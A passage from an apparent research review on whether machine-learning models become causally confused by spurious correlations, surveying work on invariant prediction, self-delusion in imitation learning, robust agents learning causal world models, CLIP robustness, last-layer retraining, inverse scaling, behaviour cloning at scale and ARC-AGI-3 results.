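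Labels do provide a clue, though. If shorts caused purchases at some fixed rate and nothing else mattered, that rate would be the same in both towns. It isn't, so something else must be at work. Methods for "invariant prediction" use clues of this kind. One of them appears in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), which Krueger wrote with colleagues and from which he and Kirk adapted their argument. The method, REx, adds a penalty to ordinary training when a model's error differs between domains:

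β · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ) + Σ Rₑ

Here Rₑ is the average error in domain e, and β sets the weight on the unevenness. With β = 0, this is ERM again. Krueger and his colleagues tested it on telling low handwritten digits from high ones, with the digits coloured red or green. Green digits were high 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. Using shape alone, a model could get at most 75% right. ERM got 87.4% right in training and 17.1% in the test, because it had learned to rely on colour. With the variance penalty, the figures were 71.5% and 68.7%.

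The remark that Kirk and Krueger borrowed accompanies a theorem about this method. Even if the training domains included every possible intervention on the inputs, what ERM learned would depend on how much data came from each domain. If nearly all the digits came from domains where colour predicts well, the model would rely on colour. The theorem itself proves that a model with equal error across all those domains must have learned the causal mechanism, provided the causes of Y are among the inputs. In the ice-cream example, the weather is not an input, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The method's practical results are also modest. In a standard suite of tests where researchers could not use the test domain to choose their settings, ERM scored 52.0% and REx 52.1% on the coloured digits, where guessing would score 50%.

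### How well hidden the weather is

Whether the arithmetic describes a language model depends on how much the text reveals about the hidden cause. Text often contains clues. A passage that mentions shorts may also mention the month, the town or the sun cream, and a model that reads the whole passage can use these details to predict Y instead of relying on a single value of P(Y | X).

Suppose passages mention sun cream nine times as often on sunny days as on dull ones, whatever people are wearing. For a passage that mentions both shorts and sun cream, the pooled model would estimate 0.882. The correct figures are 0.892 in the sunny town and 0.835 in the dull one, so the error in the dull town falls from 0.191 to 0.047. A longer text would help more, because a diary covering twenty days in one town is nearly as good as a label.

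Mentioning sun cream removes most of the error in the pooled model's predictions about people in shorts, but only about a tenth of the false effect it attributes to shorts. When a passage mentions sun cream but no shorts, the model estimates a 0.445 chance of a purchase, so shorts still seem to raise that chance by 0.437, compared with 0.487 when sun cream isn't mentioned. The apparent effect disappears only when the context makes the weather certain. Good predictions in a new place are therefore weak evidence that a model has the causes right.

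It also matters which hidden causes exist in real training data. An early reader of the post suggested the web address a passage came from and the memory limits of the computer a program was written for. The reader couldn't see why either would do more than make a model incompetent, and thought many small, local hidden causes would be less worrying than one that affected the whole dataset.

Leventov suggested that a network could invent the missing variable, but the network can't always check whether its invention is correct. In the sunny town, the records of shorts and ice cream would be exactly the same whether sunshine drives everything or shorts really do raise purchases from 0.315 to 0.835, so no quantity of those records can distinguish the two explanations. A network might still favour sunshine, correctly, because that fits with everything else it has read about heat. Records from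 the dull town would also count against the theory that only shorts matter, provided the network could tell the towns apart. Whether a network can find a hidden cause therefore depends on what else is in the data, and Leventov and the post's defenders each described a case that occurs.

### When the model writes its own evidence

Inferring hidden facts from context becomes riskier once the model starts to write the context itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew beforehand.

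The model predicts perfectly. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of ½. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there.

Then the model has to play without being told where the prize is, so it imitates the expert by choosing at random, and picks box 1. If it treats its own choice the way it treated the expert's, it infers that the prize is in box 1, because the expert in its training data always opened the right box. Had it picked box 2, it would have inferred with equal certainty that the prize was there. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The expert's knowledge is a hidden common cause of the choice and the outcome, as sunshine was in the shorts example.

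The cure is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention. Writing θ for the box that holds the prize, a for the choice and o for what the box turns out to contain, the right prediction is

P(o | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) · P(θ) = ½,

which is the adjustment formula again. The model should learn from what happens after it acts, but not from the fact that it acted.

A second example uses five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model tries a machine and loses, the loss alone should divide that machine's odds of being the best, relative to any other, by three. But a model that treats its own choice as an expert's also multiplies those odds by six, because an expert is six times as likely to pick a machine if it is the best. Together, the two factors double the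 odds, so losing on a machine makes the model rate it more likely to be the best. Ortega and colleagues report three runs of twenty rounds. In one, the model chose the same wrong machine nineteen times and won five times. Another run also settled mostly on a wrong machine. When they treated the model's choices as interventions, all three runs had moved to the best machine by the end.

A language model is in a similar position when its own sentences become part of its input. The people who wrote its training text knew things they didn't write down, so their assertions were usually evidence for what they asserted. The model can mistakenly treat its own assertions as evidence too. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it twice, but it repeats the claim.

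This happens only when the expert knew a fact that the observations don't reveal. Ortega and colleagues point out that the delusion is negligible when the context makes that fact obvious. Ordinary reinforcement learning also avoids the delusion, because its standard methods treat actions as choices and not as evidence. For imitation, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act, asking the expert what they would have done in the same position, and training the model towards that answer while the game continues from the model's own move.

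This remedy needs a live expert. With recordings alone, the method fails once the model's move differs from the recorded one, because the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that starts with the model's move doesn't help, since the hidden fact may have been different there. Ortega and colleagues say this would be true even with a recording of every possible sequence, and they left learning from recordings alone as an open problem. This supports Kirk and Krueger's claim that static pretraining has a defect that scale won't fix. The defect need not threaten alignment research on language models, though, since RLHF already trains a model on text it wrote itself.

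### Learning to experiment by reading

Fixed data can contain interventions, contrary to the last premise. Text is full of other people's experiments, from medical trials to accounts of how somebody found a bug. Readers of a trial report didn't assign the treatments, but they can still learn from the results what the treatment does. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) write in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational".

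A system can in principle learn how to experiment by watching, not just learn the results of old experiments. Suppose that every recording shows an expert who changes each variable in turn, sees what happens, and then uses the findings to reach a goal. Changing each variable in turn is a fixed routine, so it is easy to copy. A system that copies it in a new situation will gather all the information it needs there, and nothing in principle prevents it from using that information as the expert would.

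Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent to imitate recordings of an expert working with five variables, A to E, whose causal connections changed in every episode. The expert experimented on all five variables, then tried to make one of them as large as possible. D never influenced E in the recordings, even indirectly, but in the test it was part of the main way to influence E. The agent worked this out from its own experiments and earned nearly the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of four simpler strategies, two of which relied on correlations. An agent that could only observe during the test couldn't do the same.

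Explanations helped in harder tasks. In one set, an agent had to pick up the object that was the odd one out in colour, shape or texture, without knowing which of these counted. The researchers also made a version in which the rewarded object was unique in all three respects, so the rewards could not show which feature mattered. The training data were perfectly confounded, as in CoinRun, where the coin always lay beside the wall. The agents also learned to predict short explanations of why a choice was right. When no single object was unique in all three respects, agents whose explanations had mentioned shape chose by shape, and the same was true for colour and texture.

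Finally, Lampinen and colleagues gave a text version of this task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features ever mattered. Chinchilla could then discover by experiment when the third mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

These results are good evidence for Evans's view that a model can learn a lot about causes by reading. The apparent conflict with Ortega and colleagues may come from a difference between the experts. The expert with the boxes acted on knowledge that was missing from the record, whereas the expert in the five-variable task learned everything through recorded experiments. The internet contains both kinds of record, so a model trained on it could learn sound habits from a laboratory notebook and misplaced confidence from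 an expert's unexplained advice.

The study also has limits, most of which Lampinen and colleagues state. The causal structures were small and had no feedback loops, the agents had one input and one action for each variable, and the researchers had selected the prompt examples for good performance. They still expected active training to produce more reliable strategies. A model that can experiment also may not do so. The ice-cream seller could give shorts to half its customers at random, find that both groups buy at the same rate, and drop the idea that shorts lead people to buy, but it would first have to treat a correlation that had always held as open to question.

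### What robustness requires

Richens and Everitt (2024) give the most general result in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They show that an agent that copes well with changed conditions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, whatever its training or architecture. The result does not address what a given dataset can teach.

Ice-cream sales can illustrate how the proof works. A shopkeeper decides each night whether to order stock for the next day, and ordering pays if the chance of a sale is above one half. That chance is 0.25 without sun and 0.9 with it. The shopkeeper learns that the sun will now shine on a share q of days, chosen at random. The chance of a sale is then 0.25 + 0.65q, so a perfect shopkeeper starts ordering when q passes 0.385. If sunshine raised the chance of a sale only to 0.7, the shopkeeper would start ordering at 0.556. An observer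 who knows what the shopkeeper gains from each outcome can therefore work out how strongly sunshine affects sales from the value of q at which the decision changes. The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition for the rest of the proof. To keep control of an outcome whatever changes, an agent must know how its immediate causes affect it, then how *their* causes affect them, and so on back.

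Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent makes the best possible decision under every shift in a certain large set, its decisions determine the causal structure and probabilities of everything that influences its success. If its decisions fall slightly short of the best, they determine an approximate model. This model may miss weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall as long as the shortfall is small. Richens and Everitt also prove that an agent with such a model has enough information to act well under those shifts.

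The conditions are demanding:

- The set of shifts includes interventions on every variable in the environment, and random mixtures of them.
- The agent is told what has changed. This makes the result stronger, since coping with an unannounced change is harder and so requires at least as much knowledge.
- Conditions must affect which decision is best.
- The agent's decision must not influence the environment on its way to affecting the outcome. This holds for a shopkeeper who can't change the weather, but it excludes most robots.
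- The result covers "almost all" environments, leaving out a few in which the numbers happen to cancel exactly.

Richens and Everitt illustrate the ability they mean with a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor can't learn by trying things at random, so must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

This theorem makes precise Kirk's remark that a general intelligence would almost by definition not be causally confused. Anyone who expects developers to achieve thorough robustness can conclude that causal understanding will come with it. But the theorem doesn't show that any particular training method will achieve such robustness. Richens and Everitt say that if the training data don't determine the causal model, an agent cannot learn it and therefore cannot generalise. To adapt to new conditions, a learner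 that has only pairs of observations must solve a hidden causal discovery problem, which is in general impossible without interventions or further assumptions. This agrees with what Kirk and Krueger say about the records of shorts and ice cream from one town.

The theorem also supports the view that wrong goals will persist after systems become competent. An agent with a causal model of its environment can use it to pursue any objective defined on that environment, without new data. Richens and Everitt suggest this may explain how narrow training can produce broad competence. But Krueger's question about internal reasoning remains open, because the theorem concerns what an observer could reconstruct from an agent's decisions, and two agents might compute identical decisions in quite different ways.

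Later work relaxes some of the conditions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions change their environment, such as robots. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) pursues similar theorems for decisions under uncertainty.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace changing conditions with varied goals. Their agent lives in one unchanging environment that it can observe completely, and it must achieve sequences of up to n subgoals. If it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, then its decisions reveal every probability P of moving from one state to another, with an error of at most

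√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on sequences of up to 101 subgoals, the probability of a transition that happens half the time can therefore be recovered to within 0.075. Longer sequences require a more accurate model, even if the agent often fails. An agent that only has to get the next step right need not have learned such a model.

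This theorem assumes complete observation, which rules out hidden causes like the weather, so it doesn't apply to Kirk and Krueger's example. It also guarantees much less about rare events. For a transition that happens one time in a hundred, the same agent's error could be as large as 0.015, which is more than the 0.01 probability itself. An agent could carry out long and complicated tasks well and still fail to learn that one of its actions occasionally causes a disaster.

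## What scale and ordinary engineering have fixed

Only experiments can settle whether ordinary training produces the robust agents that Richens and Everitt's theorem describes. Many experiments since 2020 report fewer out-of-distribution failures, but the improvements count directly against Kirk and Krueger's thesis only if they came from larger models and more data, and did not need a special method or a system that could act and observe the results.

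### Special methods against well-tuned ERM

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for making image classifiers work in unfamiliar domains, and most reported gains over ERM. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether those gains held up in a fair comparison. Its test suite, DomainBed, contained seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain at a time, trained on the others, and gave ERM and eight specialised methods twenty attempts each to find good settings, training 45,900 neural networks in total.

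ERM averaged 67.0% on the hidden domains, while the specialised methods' averages ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared their ERM with earlier published results on four datasets. It beat the best earlier result on all four, for example by 67.5% to 65.5% on one set of everyday objects. They suspected that the improvement came from ordinary engineering, namely a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images.

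However, six of the seven datasets hardly test for causal confusion. A cartoon of a dog looks different from a photograph of one, but the features that make it a dog are much the same. Only the coloured digits, which Krueger and his colleagues had used to test REx, involve a concept shift. Results on that dataset depended heavily on how the researchers chose the settings.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, all datasets | Best special method, all datasets | ERM, coloured digits | Best special method, coloured digits |
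|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| One whole training domain at a time | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 42.6% |
| Examples from the hidden domain | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

When settings were chosen with a few looks at the hidden domain, the best special method beat ERM by almost twelve points on the coloured digits. When they were chosen with held-out examples from the training domains, that advantage vanished, because this favours settings that rely on colour, which predicts well in those domains. Holding out one whole training domain at a time left the best special method about eight points ahead of ERM, but both scored below the 50% expected from guessing. So on this dataset, a special method clearly beat guessing only when somebody already had data from the domain where the model would be used.

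*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* left open the possibility of better methods, and *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) later reported one. It used a test in which a correlation found in the training domains was reversed in the hidden domain. There, ERM got 21.1% right, thirteen existing methods got between 20.3% and 27.6%, and the new method got 59.9%, with almost no loss in the other domains. That gain came entirely from a method built for robustness. However, it was reported by the method's inventors, and such gains had often disappeared in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison.

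### More varied data

The next large improvement came from companies trying to build better general-purpose models. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match pictures with text from 400 million captioned images. It could then classify images in a standard collection such as ImageNet without training on that collection's labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that this approach reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted versions of it by up to 75%. OpenAI's explanation was that a model can't exploit quirks of a dataset it never trained on.

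CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested the possible causes one by one. They had to allow for the fact that a more accurate model usually does better on shifted data too. They therefore used a measure called effective robustness:

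ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on ImageNet, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β gives the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary ImageNet model with the same acc₁. For example, most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a new set of images collected in nearly the same way, while CLIP loses 6. If an ordinary model and a CLIP model both score 76% on ImageNet, but the ordinary model scores 64% on ImageNetV2 and the CLIP model scores 70%, the CLIP model's effective robustness is 6 points.

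Captions turned out not to be the reason. Fang and colleagues found the original text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures and trained one model on the captions and another on the usual class labels. The two were about equally robust. Size wasn't the reason either, since earlier studies had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. What mattered was how varied the images were. (*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause an open question a year later.)

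This supports the view that ordinary research will solve the problem, because companies collect varied data anyway. It also fits Kirk and Krueger's claim that more data of the same kind won't help. But varied data could make a model robust in two ways. The model might learn what a dog looks like well enough to recognise one in a style it has never seen, or its training data might already include the style it is tested on.

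*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) separated these explanations for CLIP. Earlier researchers had removed near-duplicates of the test images from training data like CLIP's and found that CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out that this left millions of other sketches and paintings in the data. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and trained classifiers to tell photographs from "renditions" such as drawings and clip art. At least 7.9% of a collection of 200 million web images (about 16 million) were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. After near-duplicates were removed, renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the collection.

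They then trained CLIP models on 57 million images, almost all natural photographs. These models did much worse on drawings and paintings. The researchers concluded that training on web data "merely creates the illusion" of out-of-distribution generalisation. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) similarly suggested that overlap with the training data explains part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts and found that CLIP was not robust to artificial ones.

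A company that wants to classify drawings may not care which explanation is right, because it can add drawings to the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already made this point about cartoons. Kirk and Krueger were more worried about tasks that people have rarely or never demonstrated, for which nobody has anything like 16 million examples.

More recent evidence is less discouraging. Older tests used blur and compression, which are common on the web, so *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six image distortions that even web-scale datasets were unlikely to contain. These were hard for Gemini and GPT-4o, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers, whereas people had previously done better than models at this kind of task. Some of the progress therefore seems to be real generalisation. However, as with most of DomainBed, the relation between image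 and answer stays the same, so success on LAION-C is weak evidence of how models handle spurious correlations that reverse.

The same disagreement has arisen over models that combine vision with language. Engineers often build these by training a small adapter to turn a vision model's output into input for a language model. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes a case where the vision model can recognise a zebra and the language model has learned what a zebra is, but the combination fails because the adapter's training data contained no zebras. The study used a vision model trained only on images, since the usual choice, CLIP, has already learned from text. *Prompt the Unseen* (2025) is more optimistic, reporting that adapters generalise meaningfully to labels absent from their training data, even with vision models trained without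 text. The two papers used different tests, so both could be right. In practice, an engineer could add the missing category to the adapter's training data.

### The green stop sign

Kirk and Krueger suspected that a spurious correlation made DALL-E 2 draw red stop signs when asked for green ones, while one of their readers blamed CLIP, the component that DALL-E 2 used to interpret requests. *image scaling works*, a commentary on DALL-E 2's failures, supports the reader's explanation. CLIP's text component was basic, with only about 60 million parameters, and it had learned by matching whole captions to whole images, which requires little tracking of which colour belongs to which object. The commentary predicts that using an existing language model as the text component would greatly reduce such errors without a new architecture.

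The two explanations predict different errors. If the spurious correlation caused the red stop sign, DALL-E 2 should have had more trouble with a green stop sign than with a green box. If the text component caused it, the model should also have mixed up colours for objects that have no usual colour, and it did. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* shows DALL-E 2's response to a request for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table underneath. Most of the shapes and colours appeared, but the model combined them incorrectly. Spheres are not usually red, so no correlation in the training data explains this. Both causes could still have contributed to the red stop sign.

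The blog claimed to have won a three-year bet about progress on such images within three months. Its test images were of subjects like stained glass, not stop signs, but the speed suggests that much of the problem was ordinary engineering. An image model that draws a green stop sign on request has learned to follow descriptions, and it can do this without understanding why stop signs are red.

### Overriding a feature the model has already learned

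The question Kirk and Krueger considered most important was whether fine-tuning can override spurious correlations. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), published a few months before their post, is still among the clearest evidence on it. One experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting pictures of birds onto backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so only 240 of the 4,795 images break the pattern. A model trained by ERM gets 98.1% right on average, but 74.9% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

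Kirichenko and colleagues kept this network but discarded its last layer, which turns the features the network detects into an answer. They trained a new last layer on a small dataset where each kind of bird appeared equally often on each background. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 92.9%, slightly above the best method that retrained the whole network. They did the same for hair colour in celebrity photographs and for two language tasks, using BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia.

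| Task | Misleading feature | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mentions of groups such as Muslims | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

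The method works because the network has learned about birds as well as backgrounds. The researchers trained another model on data in which the pattern had no exceptions. It got 38.4% right in the worst group, but when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it got 94%, almost as good as a model trained on balanced data. The reader of the 2022 post who suspected that networks learn both the cause and the spurious correlation was right about Waterbirds. So was the commenter who cited the experiment to argue that a little retraining could be enough.

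In these cases fine-tuning reduced the network's reliance on the spurious feature without removing it. The network still detects backgrounds, but the new last layer gives them less weight. Someone who shares Krueger's concern with a model's internal reasoning could reasonably consider this insufficient.

The method also works only if the network has learned the right feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had a simple digit in the top half and something more complicated below. When the digit always predicted the answer in training, networks relied on it completely and got 0% accuracy in the worst group once the digit no longer predicted the answer. For most of these datasets, the researchers could still recover the content of the lower half from the network's features. They could not do so reliably when the lower half was a small photograph of a car or truck and the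 digit predicted the answer in every training image.

The goal of another test was to make an ImageNet model judge objects by shape instead of texture. Retraining the last layer raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network from scratch on images with altered textures gave 81.4%.

Most importantly, the researchers knew that the background was misleading and had data in which it wasn't. Nobody has a balanced dataset for every spurious correlation on the internet. The bird was also visible in every image, whereas in Kirk and Krueger's example the model's inputs don't include the weather, so reweighting could not make it rely on sunshine.

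Fine-tuning can also reduce robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it less robust to shifted versions of ImageNet, though it stays more robust than a model trained on ImageNet from the start. Training on the narrow dataset rewards the use of patterns that hold only there. Balanced data helped on Waterbirds because it didn't reward such patterns, so whether fine-tuning fixes spurious correlations depends mostly on the data used.

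### When larger models do worse

The problem in Waterbirds also occurs in language models, where the misleading pattern can be in the prompt. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) collected eleven tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. One task, called hindsight neglect, asks whether somebody was right to take a bet. Suppose Anna has a 90% chance of losing £100 and a 10% chance of winning £5. If she takes the bet and happens to win, she was still wrong to take it. But in all the worked examples in the prompt, the good bets won and the bad ones lost. A model can therefore answer the examples correctly by looking at the outcome and ignoring the odds, and larger models were better at picking up this shortcut.

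The trend often reversed with more scale. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues tested models with up to 540 billion parameters, trained with five times as much computing power as those in the original tests. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four of the eleven tasks, and on six it fell and then rose again. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 reversed the trend on hindsight neglect. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, data or training method, so nobody outside the company can say whether scale or something else produced that result.

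This makes forecasting difficult, because scale appears to strengthen spurious correlations when only the smaller models are tested but to eliminate them when the largest are included. The task is also easier to solve by reasoning than Kirk and Krueger's example, because the prompt states the odds, so a model that knows what makes a bet sensible can ignore the misleading examples.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts accurately also learns the laws behind what it predicts. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it could predict new paths very accurately. Newton explained such paths with a single law, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them. They then fine-tuned the model to predict the forces and looked for the simplest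 formula that fitted its answers. The formulas were nothing like Newton's law, and different sets of solar systems produced different formulas. The model seemed to have learned many local rules of thumb for continuing an orbit.

This supports Kirk and Krueger in a harder case than their own. Their example left out the weather, whereas a planet's path reveals its acceleration and therefore much about the forces on it. The model could have learned the law but didn't need to. It was also trained only on orbits, while a language model has seen Newton's law stated in thousands of textbooks, which was Evans's reason for optimism. The result is therefore weak evidence about what language models know about gravity. It is more relevant to subjects where the training text records what happened without explaining why.

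Video generators are an intermediate case, since they learn from recordings of real events. *YoCausal* (2026) ranked a number of them by their grasp of causality, and larger and newer models tended to rank higher, with correlations of 0.70 for the number of parameters and 0.62 for release date. Size therefore accounts for about half of the variation in rank. Some of that could be due to the different architecture that newer generators use, which *YoCausal* credits with substantial improvements in most model families. On one of its measures, however, a generator with 13 billion parameters scored lower than an older one from the same family with 2 billion.

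### Scaling up imitation

The strongest claim that scale reduces causal confusion comes from imitation learning. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained models to play 3D video games from more than 8,300 hours of recorded human play. The models receive recent images and their own recent actions, and output key presses and mouse movements. People tend to hold a key down for a while, so a model can learn to repeat its last action instead of using the images. The researchers suggest that simply scaling up the model and the data may be a practical solution.

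They began with a miniature version of the brake light. A small network learns from five inputs, namely whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake light is on from the moment before, and three random numbers. The correct rule is to brake for obstacles and ignore the rest. They measured how well a network had learned it by

c = log p(brake | obstacle, no light) − log p(brake | light, no obstacle).

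A network that brakes with probability 0.9 in the first situation and 0.09 in the second scores about 2.3, the natural logarithm of the ratio between them, and a perfect network would score infinity. Networks with more layers learned the correct rule faster. A network that could only add up weighted inputs made no progress, even though a weighted sum would have been enough to solve the task.

This is a real effect of network depth, but ERM should eventually succeed on this task. The expert starts braking when an obstacle appears, while the light is still off, and stops braking when the obstacle is gone, while the light is still on. These moments are rare, but they are in the recordings and the obstacle is visible in the network's input, so more training on them can only help. In Kirk and Krueger's example, the cause is hidden, so there are no such moments to learn from.

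In a real video game, nobody can list the correct causes of every key press. Yue and colleagues therefore used a different "causality score". They took a sequence of images and actions, replaced some of the images with images from other scenes in the same game, left the actions alone, and measured how much the model's output changed:

score = Σ KL( f(images, actions), f(altered images, actions) )

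KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the sum is over many stretches of play. A model that only repeats its last action would score zero, because altering the images would not affect it. The researchers compared models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 6% to 100% of about 7,000 hours of play. Scores generally rose with model size and data, except with the smallest dataset.

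The score measures how much a model relies on the images, not whether it relies on the right things in them. In de Haan and colleagues' original example, the misleading brake light was part of the image, so a driving model that watched the dashboard and ignored pedestrians could get a high causality score. The scores also kept rising after models had begun to overfit and were getting worse at predicting new recordings. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that reliance on the images and good generalisation don't always go together.

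The models' play improved less smoothly than their scores. In a simple shooting game the researchers built for testing, the four models scored 24, 21, 28 and 37 in order of size. In a racing game, they took 42, 37, 44 and 37 seconds per lap.

Part of the success also came from changes other than scale. The model copied better when a separate component decoded its actions than when it predicted them directly. People also watched a trained model play, took over when it got stuck, and recorded how they rescued it. These corrections made up less than 1% of the annotated data, but they covered situations the model's own actions had created, which ordinary recordings lack.

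In one case, a software problem looked just like causal confusion. The models did well on recordings but badly in live play. Yue and colleagues traced much of the gap to video compression, and some of it to shrinking the images with one function in training and another in play. People could not see the difference between the resulting images, but it affected the model. Using the same function for both fixed that part of the problem. Good scores on recordings with poor live play are therefore weak evidence of causal confusion until somebody has ruled out such causes.

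The models still struggled with a maze in the game Quake, where the player has to press three red buttons to unlock a door. Without help, the model consistently failed to press them all. The researchers expected this, because pressing a button is a tiny part of a recording and leaving it out barely increases the model's error. A person who understood that the buttons open the door would be unlikely to forget them. When the researchers gave the instruction "press the red button", the model succeeded much more often. The instruction supplied what the model had not learned from the recordings, somewhat as Kirk and Krueger imagined language might.

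Other imitation studies differ on how much scale helps. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) trained imitators to play a table-top game in which each player moves a peg to hit a ball into the opponent's goal. An imitator trained on 80,000 steps of human play learned to follow the ball, but after a collision it drifted to the edge of the board and stayed there, because the recordings contained no examples of recovering from there. *KlaskTron-IL* then used artificial data and increased the amount about sixtyfold, to five million steps. The imitator touched the ball more and reacted faster, but its results did not measurably improve and remained slightly below the expert's.

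That network had only two layers of 64 units each, so it may have been too small to benefit. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) found that imitating human-like behaviour could require models with 500 million parameters, even when given an exact description of the situation instead of images. On earlier artificial benchmarks, larger models had made little difference. If this applies to the table-top game, the small network's result with five million steps is weak evidence of what a large model could learn from the same data. But a larger network would still have no recordings of how to get away from the wall. The easiest remedy is probably the one Yue and colleagues used, in which a person takes over and demonstrates it.

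### Games without instructions

The fastest recent progress has been on tasks where a system can experiment. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small, unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the highest score by a leading AI model was 0.50%. The foundation reported 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July and, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 62.7% for OpenAI's newest model in September.

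The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the model the game, keeps a record and passes on its moves. The foundation treats this as the like-for-like figure. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own tools for managing what stays in the model's context. The 37-point difference is due to the tools. The model had learned nothing more about causes, but it could make better use of what it had found out during the game. In 2022 Krueger said he was much more optimistic about models with tools than about models alone, and this result supports his view.

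The cause of the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in less than six months is less clear. It could be larger models, more reinforcement learning, practice on similar games or all of these, and the scores alone don't show which. Whatever its cause, the gain counts against Kirk and Krueger's doubt that a model could keep up through further training when its own actions changed its situation. In these games a model can adapt within a single session by trying things and using the results, much as Lampinen and colleagues' agents did with five variables.

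However, these games are a favourable setting for that ability. The player can press a button and see what it does, so the data include interventions. A failed experiment uses up only a few moves. And because the games are new, a model starts with few false assumptions about them. Kirk and Krueger were concerned with a model that has learned a misleading correlation from extensive reading about a familiar subject and does not test it. A version of ARC-AGI-3 that examined this would use games that look familiar but work differently. For example, it could disconnect a red button that has always opened the door, and count how many times the player presses it before trying something else.

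## Whether commercial incentives reach the whole problem

Companies have good reason to raise a public score like the one for ARC-AGI-3, because customers and investors can see it, but many failures have no public score. The argument that companies will fix causal confusion because it makes products worse applies only to failures that hurt the company and that the company finds out about.

### Who pays for a failure, and when

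A coding assistant whose programs don't run annoys its user within minutes, and the user may switch to a competitor. An AI that gives away shorts to sell more ice cream is nearly as easy to catch, because the shop's owner sees the cost of the shorts and no rise in sales. Companies will probably fix failures like these without help from safety researchers.

Rare failures are harder to catch, even when the company would bear the whole cost. Suppose an agent makes a $1 million mistake once in every 100,000 tasks. That averages $10 a task, enough to worry most companies. But a test of 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of containing no such mistake, so the company will probably release the agent without knowing about the problem.

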